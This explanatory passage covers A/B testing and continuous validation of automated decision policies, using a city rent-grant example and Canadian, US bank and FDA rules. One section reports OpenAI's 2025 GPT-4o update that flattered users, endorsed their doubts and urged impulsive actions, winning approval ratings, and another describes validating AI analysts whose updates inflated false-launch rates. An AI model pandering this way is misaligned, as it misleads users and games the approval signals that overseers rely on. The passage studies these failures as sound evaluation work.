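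Kohavi and Longbotham advise starting with a small share of cases under the new policy to catch gross errors, then moving to an even split, which gives the most information for a given number of cases. If the city kept 10% of households under the new policy throughout, it would need about 6,700 households in total, instead of about 2,600 with an even split.

Changing the split partway through a test can distort the results. Suppose the new policy makes no difference, and 28% of households who apply in winter become homeless, compared with 14% of those who apply in summer. The city puts 100 of its 1,000 winter applicants under the new policy and 500 of its 1,000 summer applicants. Over both seasons, 16% of households under the new policy become homeless, compared with 23% under the old one. This is Simpson's paradox, and the city can avoid it by comparing the policies within each season.

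### How many households?

Ranking by risk leaves 47 of 200 households homeless, or 23.5%. Giving the grants to group B leaves 38 homeless, or 19%. The number of households needed in each arm, meaning the group under one policy, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.235 and 0.19, n is about 1,290. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, use a simpler rule, 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference, which gives about 1,320.

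The city would need almost 13 years to enrol 2,580 households, though thirteen cities of the same size could do it in one year. Halving the difference to be detected would quadruple the number of households needed, so even the largest companies can run short of data. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a company with revenue of $50 billion a year would need 9.2 billion users in each arm to detect a change of 0.02%.

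Analysts can estimate an effect more precisely from the same data by subtracting the part of each person's result that past behaviour predicts. If past and present results have a correlation of ρ, this cuts the variance by a fraction ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the sample needed. Websites benefit because they know how often each person clicked last month. The city would need a sample only about 3% smaller, because its risk score poorly predicts which households will lose their homes.

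Leaving out cases that the new policy wouldn't affect also helps. If a policy changes one decision in ten, restricting both arms to those decisions cuts the test to a tenth of its length. To find those decisions, the organisation has to run both policies on every case, as in a shadow run. The city gains nothing from this because its two policies treat every household differently.

### Checking the results too early

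Repeated checks cause false positives in an A/B test, just as they cause false alarms in drift monitoring. The table gives the risk of a false positive when the two policies are equally good, the checks are equally spaced, and the city stops at the first significant result.

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
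| 50 | 32% |

The risk of a false positive grows more slowly than it would with separate monthly samples, because each check reuses the earlier data, but it never stops growing. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reports that constant checking can more than double the false-positive rate in a test with 10,000 observations, and that the rate reaches 100% if the test can run forever. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes a simulated survey with no real effects, in which the researchers checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while sequential tests kept the false-positive rate below 5%.

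A sequential test allows repeated checks by demanding stronger evidence. Johari and colleagues use a version that compares how probable the data are if the policies differ with how probable they are if the policies don't:

Λ = ∫ [f_θ(data) / f₀(data)] h(θ) dθ

Here θ is a possible difference between the policies, f_θ(data) is the probability of the data if θ is the true difference, and h(θ) is the weight given to that possibility. The city can declare a difference as soon as Λ reaches 20, however often it checks. If the policies are equally good, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. On average she still has $1 after any number of games, so her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

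This flexibility can require a larger sample. In data from over 40,000 tests on a commercial platform, Johari and colleagues found that the sequential test sometimes needed two to three times as many observations as an ordinary test designed for the true effect size. But when the designer's guess was off by 30% to 50%, which they consider quite likely in practice, the sequential test typically finished sooner. All three researchers worked for or advised Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software and uses the method. Adobe has since built a similar method into its own platform, and Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues tested it on thousands of real experiments (*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, 2023).

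Sequential tests are most useful to websites, which often learn within minutes whether somebody clicked. If thirteen cities enrolled all their households in one year, almost every household would have had its decision before the first 12-month outcomes arrived, so stopping early could spare hardly anyone the worse policy. A single city that took 13 years to enroll its households could plan a few checks instead. With five checks, it could require a p-value below 0.016 each time, which keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5%. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the policies were equally good.

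### Cases that go missing

A sample-ratio mismatch occurs when the split of cases in the data differs from the planned split by too much to be chance. Suppose the city assigns 1,290 households to each policy, but finds outcomes for all 1,290 under the current policy and only 1,100 under the new one. With an even split, chance would produce a gap that large in about one test in 10,000.

The missing households could reverse the conclusion. Perhaps staff traced the households under the new policy by phone and couldn't reach many of those that had lost their homes. If the policy made no difference, about 303 households in each arm would become homeless. If 100 of those in the new-policy arm were among its 190 untraced households, the records would show 203 cases among 1,100 households. That rate, 18.5%, would be slightly better than the city had hoped for, even though the policy had no effect.

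Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that in about 6% of the company's tests, the split of users between versions differs from the planned split by more than chance is likely to explain. Microsoft's software withholds the results of any test in which the p-value for this difference is below 0.0005. In one test at MSN, Microsoft's news site, a team increased the number of cards in a picture carousel from 12 to 16. Engagement seemed to fall, but the numbers of users didn't match the planned split. Some people had used the longer carousel so much that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them. Once the team corrected this, the results showed that the longer carousel had increased engagement.

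The check can't detect losses that are the same size in both arms but affect different kinds of people in each. Organisations can look for other faults with an A/A test, in which both arms get the same policy. At the 5% significance level, about 5% of these tests should show a significant difference by chance, and a much higher rate points to a fault in the testing system.

### When one arm affects the other

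An ordinary A/B test assumes that a household's outcome depends only on the policy assigned to that household. Grants from a shared fund violate this assumption, and statisticians call the violation interference. Suppose the city puts 100 households under each policy, half from each group, and pays for both from the same 100 grants. The software handles the current policy's households first. It gives 50 grants to those in group A and, since money remains, 50 to those in group B. No grants are left for households under the new policy. Homelessness is then 17.5% under the current policy and 25% under the new one, so the new policy appears much worse even though it is better.

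The city can fix this by giving each arm its own 50 grants. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) describes this kind of trial, in which each policy has a randomly chosen group of people and a limited budget. Even with separate budgets, when a policy ranks people and helps those at the top, whether one person gets help depends on who else is in the same arm. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) explains that this dependence makes standard tests invalid and provides confidence intervals that account for it.

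Separate budgets don't help if households in both arms compete for the same flats. Larsen and colleagues describe the same problem at the ride-hailing company Lyft. If a new pricing algorithm makes passengers in one arm book more rides, fewer drivers are free for passengers in the other. The test then exaggerates the algorithm's benefit, because part of the measured difference is the other arm's loss.

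Interference can also make a test understate a benefit. Suppose a messaging feature makes people send two more messages a day if they have it, and a further one if all their friends have it. Releasing it to everyone would add three messages a day per person. In a test with an even split, about half of each person's friends have the feature, whichever arm that person is in. The friends' effect is therefore the same in both arms and cancels out, so the test finds a gain of only two.

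One remedy is to assign whole offices to one arm or the other, provided they serve separate housing markets. This requires many more households, because households at the same office share the same rents and staff. Suppose each office handles 200 households and the offices' underlying rates of homelessness typically differ from the average by 4 percentage points. The test would then need about three times as many households, or about 20 offices in each arm.

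Another remedy is to switch everyone between the two policies from one period to the next. This works well for a ride-hailing company, because a shortage of drivers soon passes. It would work badly for rent grants, because a household that rents a flat in March still occupies it in April.

Limited staff create a similar difficulty, as they did for the digital health programme that did well only in its pilot. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, 2024) uses a queueing model to show that adding participants without adding staff can shrink a programme's effect.

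### Effects that come later

Companies typically run A/B tests for about two weeks, which may be too short. People can respond to a change because it is new and then lose interest, or dislike it at first and get used to it. Larsen and colleagues describe a Bing test in which some users saw more adverts than others. Many users left Bing because of the adverts, so a later comparison of the same users was biased towards those who stayed and couldn't show the lasting effect.

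Running the test for longer causes other problems. Websites often recognise people by browser cookies, and a long test can lose more than 75% of its users as cookies disappear. The same people may then return and be assigned to the other arm. A city that knows its applicants' names would lose fewer applicants from the test, but some would still move away.

A long-term holdout is a small random share of cases that stays under the old policy after everyone else has switched. It can reveal whether a benefit fades or a harm builds up, but it works well only for large organisations, not for a single city. If the city held out 20 of its 200 households a year, it should expect 0.9 extra cases of homelessness a year, and it would have to wait more than 30 years for an 80% chance of detecting the policy's full effect. An agency with 10,000 households a year could enrol enough of them in about eight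 months and would have their outcomes a year later.

A surrogate outcome can be measured earlier than the outcome that matters and used in its place. Suppose half of all households without a grant miss a rent payment within three months. Within a year, 40% of those households become homeless, compared with 10% of the others, so the overall rate is 25%. If a policy cuts the share of households that miss a payment to 10%, the homelessness rate predicted from the surrogate is 13%.

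The prediction assumes that the policy affects homelessness only through missed payments in those three months. If a grant covers three months' rent and households fall behind in the fourth, the true rate could stay at 25%. Larsen and colleagues call this assumption notoriously hard to satisfy. Some newer methods combine several early outcomes, and Google has used early revenue and changes in how readily people click to estimate the long-term effect of adverts on revenue. The city could reasonably use missed payments to halt a test that was going badly, but it should wait for the 12-month results before claiming success.

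### An update that users liked

An A/B test can be large, long and properly randomised and still measure the wrong thing. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of a search engine that gets worse. People have to type more queries to find an answer, so a company that judged success by the number of queries would think the search engine had improved.

OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so its responses pandered to users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger or urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

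According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. OpenAI then ran A/B tests with a small number of users, tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day the company began restoring the earlier version.

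Part of the test was circular, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and testing. Testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update. The company also suspects that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

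A guardrail metric, such as how often the model endorsed a false belief or a reckless plan, could have helped. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and will block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results look good. Giving testers' doubts this much weight will sometimes delay a harmless update, but those doubts were the only warning OpenAI had. The account doesn't give the number of participants in the A/B tests or the length of the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a longer test would have turned users against the update.

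### Testing on people who have not agreed

People in an A/B test often don't know about it. One objection is that an organisation fails to respect people's dignity when it assigns them to policies in order to learn something, because it is using them for its own purposes and should give them a chance to refuse. This matters more in public services than on most websites, because a tenant who needs help with the rent can't go elsewhere. As Liu and colleagues observe, people subject to an institution's decisions can only respond, appeal or contest them. Another objection is that the test treats people unequally, since two households in identical circumstances may get different answers because of a random number.

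Kohavi and Longbotham reply that "Shipping code is, in fact, an experiment". Releasing a new policy to everyone also exposes people to unknown effects without their consent, but leaves no comparison group to reveal any harm. Harm is a real possibility because only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's platform improved the measures they were meant to improve. A gradual release without a test also treats identical households differently, depending on where or when they apply.

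This is a good reply when the organisation would be entitled to adopt either policy for everybody, which Kohavi and Longbotham require for any test. They also suggest asking whether national news coverage of the experiment would cause a public relations problem. That is a weaker safeguard, because an experiment can harm people whom the public doesn't care about. Kohavi and Longbotham cite Facebook's 2014 study of how emotions spread through its network as an experiment that many people considered unethical.

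American rules on research with human subjects set a stricter standard than either question does. The Belmont Report (1979) sets out principles for biomedical and behavioural research, and the Common Rule (1991) turns them into criteria for reviewing a study. Kohavi and Longbotham single out both the risk of substantial harm and equipoise, which means that the relevant experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better.

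Equipoise depends on what the city already knows. If records from its old lottery show that grants help group B far more, the city would knowingly leave 1,290 households under the worse policy by running a full test, which would lead to about 58 extra cases of homelessness. It should change the policy without the test, unless it has decided to put the neediest first. Without such records, switching everyone at once could prevent 9 cases a year or cause 2 more, so a test is easier to defend than either making that switch or leaving the old policy unexamined.

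Asking for consent would answer the objection about dignity, but volunteers may differ from everyone else. OpenAI's plan for an optional early testing phase has this weakness. The city could instead tell all applicants about the test, publish both policies, ask an outside body to review the plan and keep the usual right of appeal. If a household wins a grant on appeal, analysts should still count it under the policy it was first assigned, because moving it to the other arm would undo the random assignment.

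## Is periodic approval enough, or must validation be continuous?

An A/B test shows how one version of a policy performs, but organisations often change that version by retraining models, adjusting thresholds or installing vendor updates. Under periodic approval, an organisation validates a version before release and reviews it on fixed dates. Under continuous validation, it also monitors the live system and validates it again whenever something important changes.

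### The case for approving a version

Good evidence takes time to collect, so it helps if the system stays the same in the meantime. The city would need almost 13 years to finish its A/B test alone. If it changed its policy every month, the results would come from a mixture of more than 150 policies.

Approval also makes somebody responsible. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, requires a senior official to complete and publish an impact assessment before a system goes live (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* adds that qualified experts must review any system with an impact level of 2 or higher. A few experts can examine one release thoroughly, but they could hardly do so every week.

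A scheduled review can also find faults that never trigger an alarm, such as the city's ranking of households by risk. Somebody has to ask whether a policy was right in the first place, and a fixed date makes this more likely.

### The case against waiting for the next review

The system in use may no longer be the one that was approved. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI agent that tests scientific hypotheses and was meant to produce false positives at most 10% of the time. Its false positive rate was 8.2% with one language model and 78% with another from the same company.

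Waiting for the next review can also cause harm. Suppose the city gives grants to group B first and reviews its software every two years. At a random time between reviews, a fault starts sending every grant to group A. On average, the fault lasts a year before the next review, and 9 more households lose their homes. A daily count of grants to each group would reveal the fault almost immediately.

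Periodic approval alone is not enough for a system that can change between reviews. A simple eligibility rule with a stable set of applicants may need little more than a log and an annual review, but a system that depends on a vendor's hosted model needs much closer attention.

### How a continuous process works

The process starts with a baseline, a record of exactly what the organisation approved. Sun and colleagues define a version as everything that can change a decision, including the model, its settings, the prompts, the code and the thresholds. The city should also record the costs it assigned to errors, the results it expects and a fixed set of cases to replay.

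The organisation has to decide at the same time what to log. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may later complain of unfair treatment of a group that nobody thought to track. The organisation can investigate such a complaint only if it kept the right data.

Next, the city sets a trigger for each level of validity and names an owner who must respond. These triggers would suit a policy that gives all 100 grants to group B:

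| Level | Expected result | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 30 of 100 group A households, none of which has a grant, become homeless | Fewer than 21 or more than 39 | The analysts who maintain the score |
| Action | No grant goes to group A while a group B household is waiting | One grant that breaks this rule, or one changed action in a replay | The head of the housing programme |
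| Consequence | 8 of 100 group B households, all of which have grants, become homeless | 14 or more | An evaluation team outside the programme |

Chance alone would set off the predictive trigger about once in 27 years and the consequence trigger about once in 35. If grants stopped working altogether, about 20 group B households a year would become homeless, and the consequence trigger would go off in about 95% of years. But the city would have to wait 12 months for the outcomes and then find out whether the grants had stopped working or group B's risk had risen for another reason.

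It is tempting to add more triggers, but Shen and colleagues warn that monitoring many metrics can overwhelm engineers with false alarms.

An owner needs the authority to stop the system. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines "effective challenge" as criticism from objective experts who have the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. An analyst whose manager can ignore every warning doesn't meet that standard.

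#### Stopping the system and bringing it back

A fallback is what the organisation does while the system is off, and the city could return to its lottery. Suppose an alarm suggests that the software has swapped the two groups' labels. Switching to the lottery prevents 4.5 cases a year if the alarm is right and causes 4.5 if it is wrong, so the city should switch if it thinks the alarm is more likely to be right than wrong.

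A fallback has to be prepared in advance. Shen and colleagues quote an early version of Canada's directive that required contingency plans in case a system became unavailable. Contingency plans are also needed for when a system is running but making bad decisions.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version. It works if an update caused the fault, but not if the cause lies outside the system, such as a rise in rents. It also requires a copy of the old version. Canada's directive has required departments to keep every released version of proprietary components, but a city that rents a hosted language model may have nothing to restore. Rollback doesn't reverse past decisions, so the city should reconsider the households that the faulty version refused. It should also mark the records from that period so that nobody retrains a model on them by mistake.

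Before the repaired system returns to use, it has to pass new tests at every level that the fault or the repair could have affected. These tests need fresh cases, because the developers may have tuned the repair to the ones that exposed the fault. The city can then run the system in shadow mode and give it a small share of live cases before restoring it fully.

### Which changes reopen which checks

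| Change | Predictive | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New population | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
| New vendor model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the city opens its grants to tenants from a neighbouring town, their risk, the effect of a grant and the supply of flats may all be different. Changing a threshold does not change the predictions. If the city raises its threshold for meetings with a debt adviser, for example, it needs to recheck decisions and outcomes only for the households that lost their offer.

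A new vendor model can change the predictions, the actions and the way staff respond to them. Reopening validation at one of these levels doesn't always require repeating a trial. If the model only sorts applicants' letters, and rerunning past letters through it gives the same categories as before, the city can reasonably keep relying on its earlier evidence about the grants.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes similar distinctions. A department must update its impact assessment if it changes the population a system affects or upgrades the system's analytical capabilities. It doesn't have to for security patches or for retraining that has no significant effect on how the system works. The guide doesn't list new thresholds, but its general rule covers any change in functionality that could affect a decision, so a new threshold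 should also require an update. The exemption for retraining is harder to apply, because a department can't know that the effect is insignificant until it has compared the system before and after retraining.

### Why repeated approval needs its own statistics

Every approval test has some chance of passing a bad version, and the chances add up. If each bad version passes with probability η, the probability that at least one of G bad versions passes is

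1 − (1 − η)^G

With η at 5%, this is 40% after ten bad versions and 92% after fifty.

Reusing the same test cases adds another problem, because developers learn how to score well on them. Sun and colleagues give the extreme example of a version that copies the right answer for every stored case and answers positive on everything else. It would pass the test perfectly, then be wrong on every new case where the right answer was negative.

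Small losses can also accumulate if the organisation compares each version only with the one before. If the city accepts any update that causes at most one more case of homelessness a year than the previous version, ten updates could add ten cases a year. Comparing every update with the same baseline prevents this.

#### A test of AI analysts that keep changing

Sun and colleagues propose continual validation for AI analysts, which are language-model agents that analyse data and make decisions from it. One of their two analysts decides, after a 14-day A/B test, whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. If the feature doesn't increase the share of users who buy something, launching it is a false launch, which the analyst may make in at most 5% of tests of such features.

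Each proposed update goes through four steps:

1. Freeze the new version.
2. Simulate new experiments, across many scenarios, in which the feature has no benefit.
3. Count the launches and calculate an upper confidence bound on the false-launch rate.
4. Deploy the version only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario.

The method limits the chance of ever deploying a version above 4.52% to 0.5%, however many updates anyone proposes. It reserves 0.1% for errors in the standard analysis that serves as a fixed baseline. Update number r gets this share of the remaining 0.4%:

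δ_r = 0.004 × 6 / (π² r²)

The first update gets 0.24%, and the nth gets 0.24% divided by n², so the tenth gets 0.0024%. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the total never exceeds 0.4%. The limit is 4.52% rather than 5% to allow for the 0.5% chance that a bad version gets through, since 0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005 ≈ 0.05.

Later updates must meet a stricter standard, so they need more simulations. Suppose there are 20 scenarios and a new version has a true false-launch rate of 3.52%. By the paper's formula, about 24,000 simulated experiments per scenario would be enough to give it a 95% chance of approval if it were the first update. If it were the tenth, it would need about 41,000.

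In the experiment, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer. It proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each method of approval, for a total of 200 rounds per method. Continual validation rejected 30 updates, of which 28 were truly above the limit and two were slightly below it. It never deployed a version above the limit.

| Method of approval | Runs that deployed a version with a false-launch rate above 5% | Highest false-launch rate |
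|---|---|---|
| No validation | 60% | 18.3% |
| "Is it better?" test | 95% | 81.7% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 4.4% |

A version passed the "is it better?" test if it was clearly more likely than the current one to launch features that work. A version that launches almost everything passes easily, which explains how the test allowed a false-launch rate of 81.7%. Improvement on one measure is a poor reason to approve an update unless the organisation also limits the harm.

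Feedback from rejections helped the developer. In one run, it proposed checking the data every day, which raised the false-launch rate to 17%. After the rejection, it devised a rule that allowed early launches only for very small p-values and adjusted the threshold on day 14. The final version had a false-launch rate of 4.3%.

Reusing a fixed benchmark also worked in this experiment, because its scenarios happened to cover all six updates that would have exceeded 5%. It was less reliable with the second analyst, which judges whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body as a reference product does. In 20% of that analyst's runs, a version above 5% was deployed.

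The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. For the drug analyst, a deployed version exceeded 5% in up to 24 of 690 other scenarios, though never by more than 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic, which makes Claude, partly funded the work. The city faces a greater difficulty because nobody can simulate whether a grant will keep a real family housed. Continual validation could check the software that analyses the city's A/B test, but not the effects of the grant policy.

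The paper also describes a useful way to handle silent vendor updates. If a language model can only choose among a fixed set of analyses, the validator can test a rule that launches the feature whenever any of them would. The error limit then holds whichever analysis the model chooses, even after the vendor replaces the model. Testing each analysis separately isn't enough. In one example, two tests each had an error rate near 5%, but using the second whenever the first found nothing raised the rate to 5.87%.

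### What the rules require

Canadian, American banking and American medical rules all call for some checking after approval, but they cover different levels of validity.

| Rules | Predictive | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Tests of the data and model before launch | Monitoring of compliance with the law | Monitoring of outcomes, without a required comparison |
| US bank guidance | Comparison of outputs with real outcomes | Attention to misuse of models | Mainly financial consequences |
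| FDA change plans | Whatever validation the plan sets out | Only if the plan covers it | A general standard of safety and effectiveness |

#### Canadian government departments

By 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis" and publish information on how well a system met its programme's objectives. That comes close to consequence validity, but the monitoring clause doesn't require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The city could truthfully publish that 92% of group B households with grants kept their homes, although 80% would have kept them without a grant.

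Changes to the directive drafted in November 2024 added accuracy tests before launch. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to correct problems. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring among the improvements. According to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for AI risk management in Canada, existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

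The directive covers pilots that affect real clients but excludes tests whose results aren't used to make decisions. It would therefore cover an A/B test of a new policy, but probably not a shadow run.

#### American banks

American banks followed SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, then monitor it and compare its outputs with real outcomes. How often a bank does this depends on how important the model is, how often it changes and what data are available. The same principles apply to models from vendors, even when the bank can't see the code.

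The guidance is strongest on predictive validity. It recognises that people can misuse an accurate model, but it defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, so the cutoff a bank applies to those estimates may not count as part of the model. It also defines model risk by "adverse financial consequences", which could leave out much of the harm to a customer whose payment the bank wrongly declines.

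Banks don't have to follow the guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms that regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, where versions can change fastest. Regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of both.

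#### Medical devices

The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines approval with continuous change. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe its planned changes to an AI device, their impact, and how it will develop, validate and release them. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one, though Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new application.

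This is a sensible compromise because the regulator can examine the validation method once, before the manufacturer has a finished update to defend. Sun and colleagues suggest that continual validation could supply the statistics for such plans. But a plan can only describe changes the manufacturer expects to make. A plan for a sepsis model could cover retraining on new patients' records, but it wouldn't by itself reveal that nurses had started to ignore the alerts.
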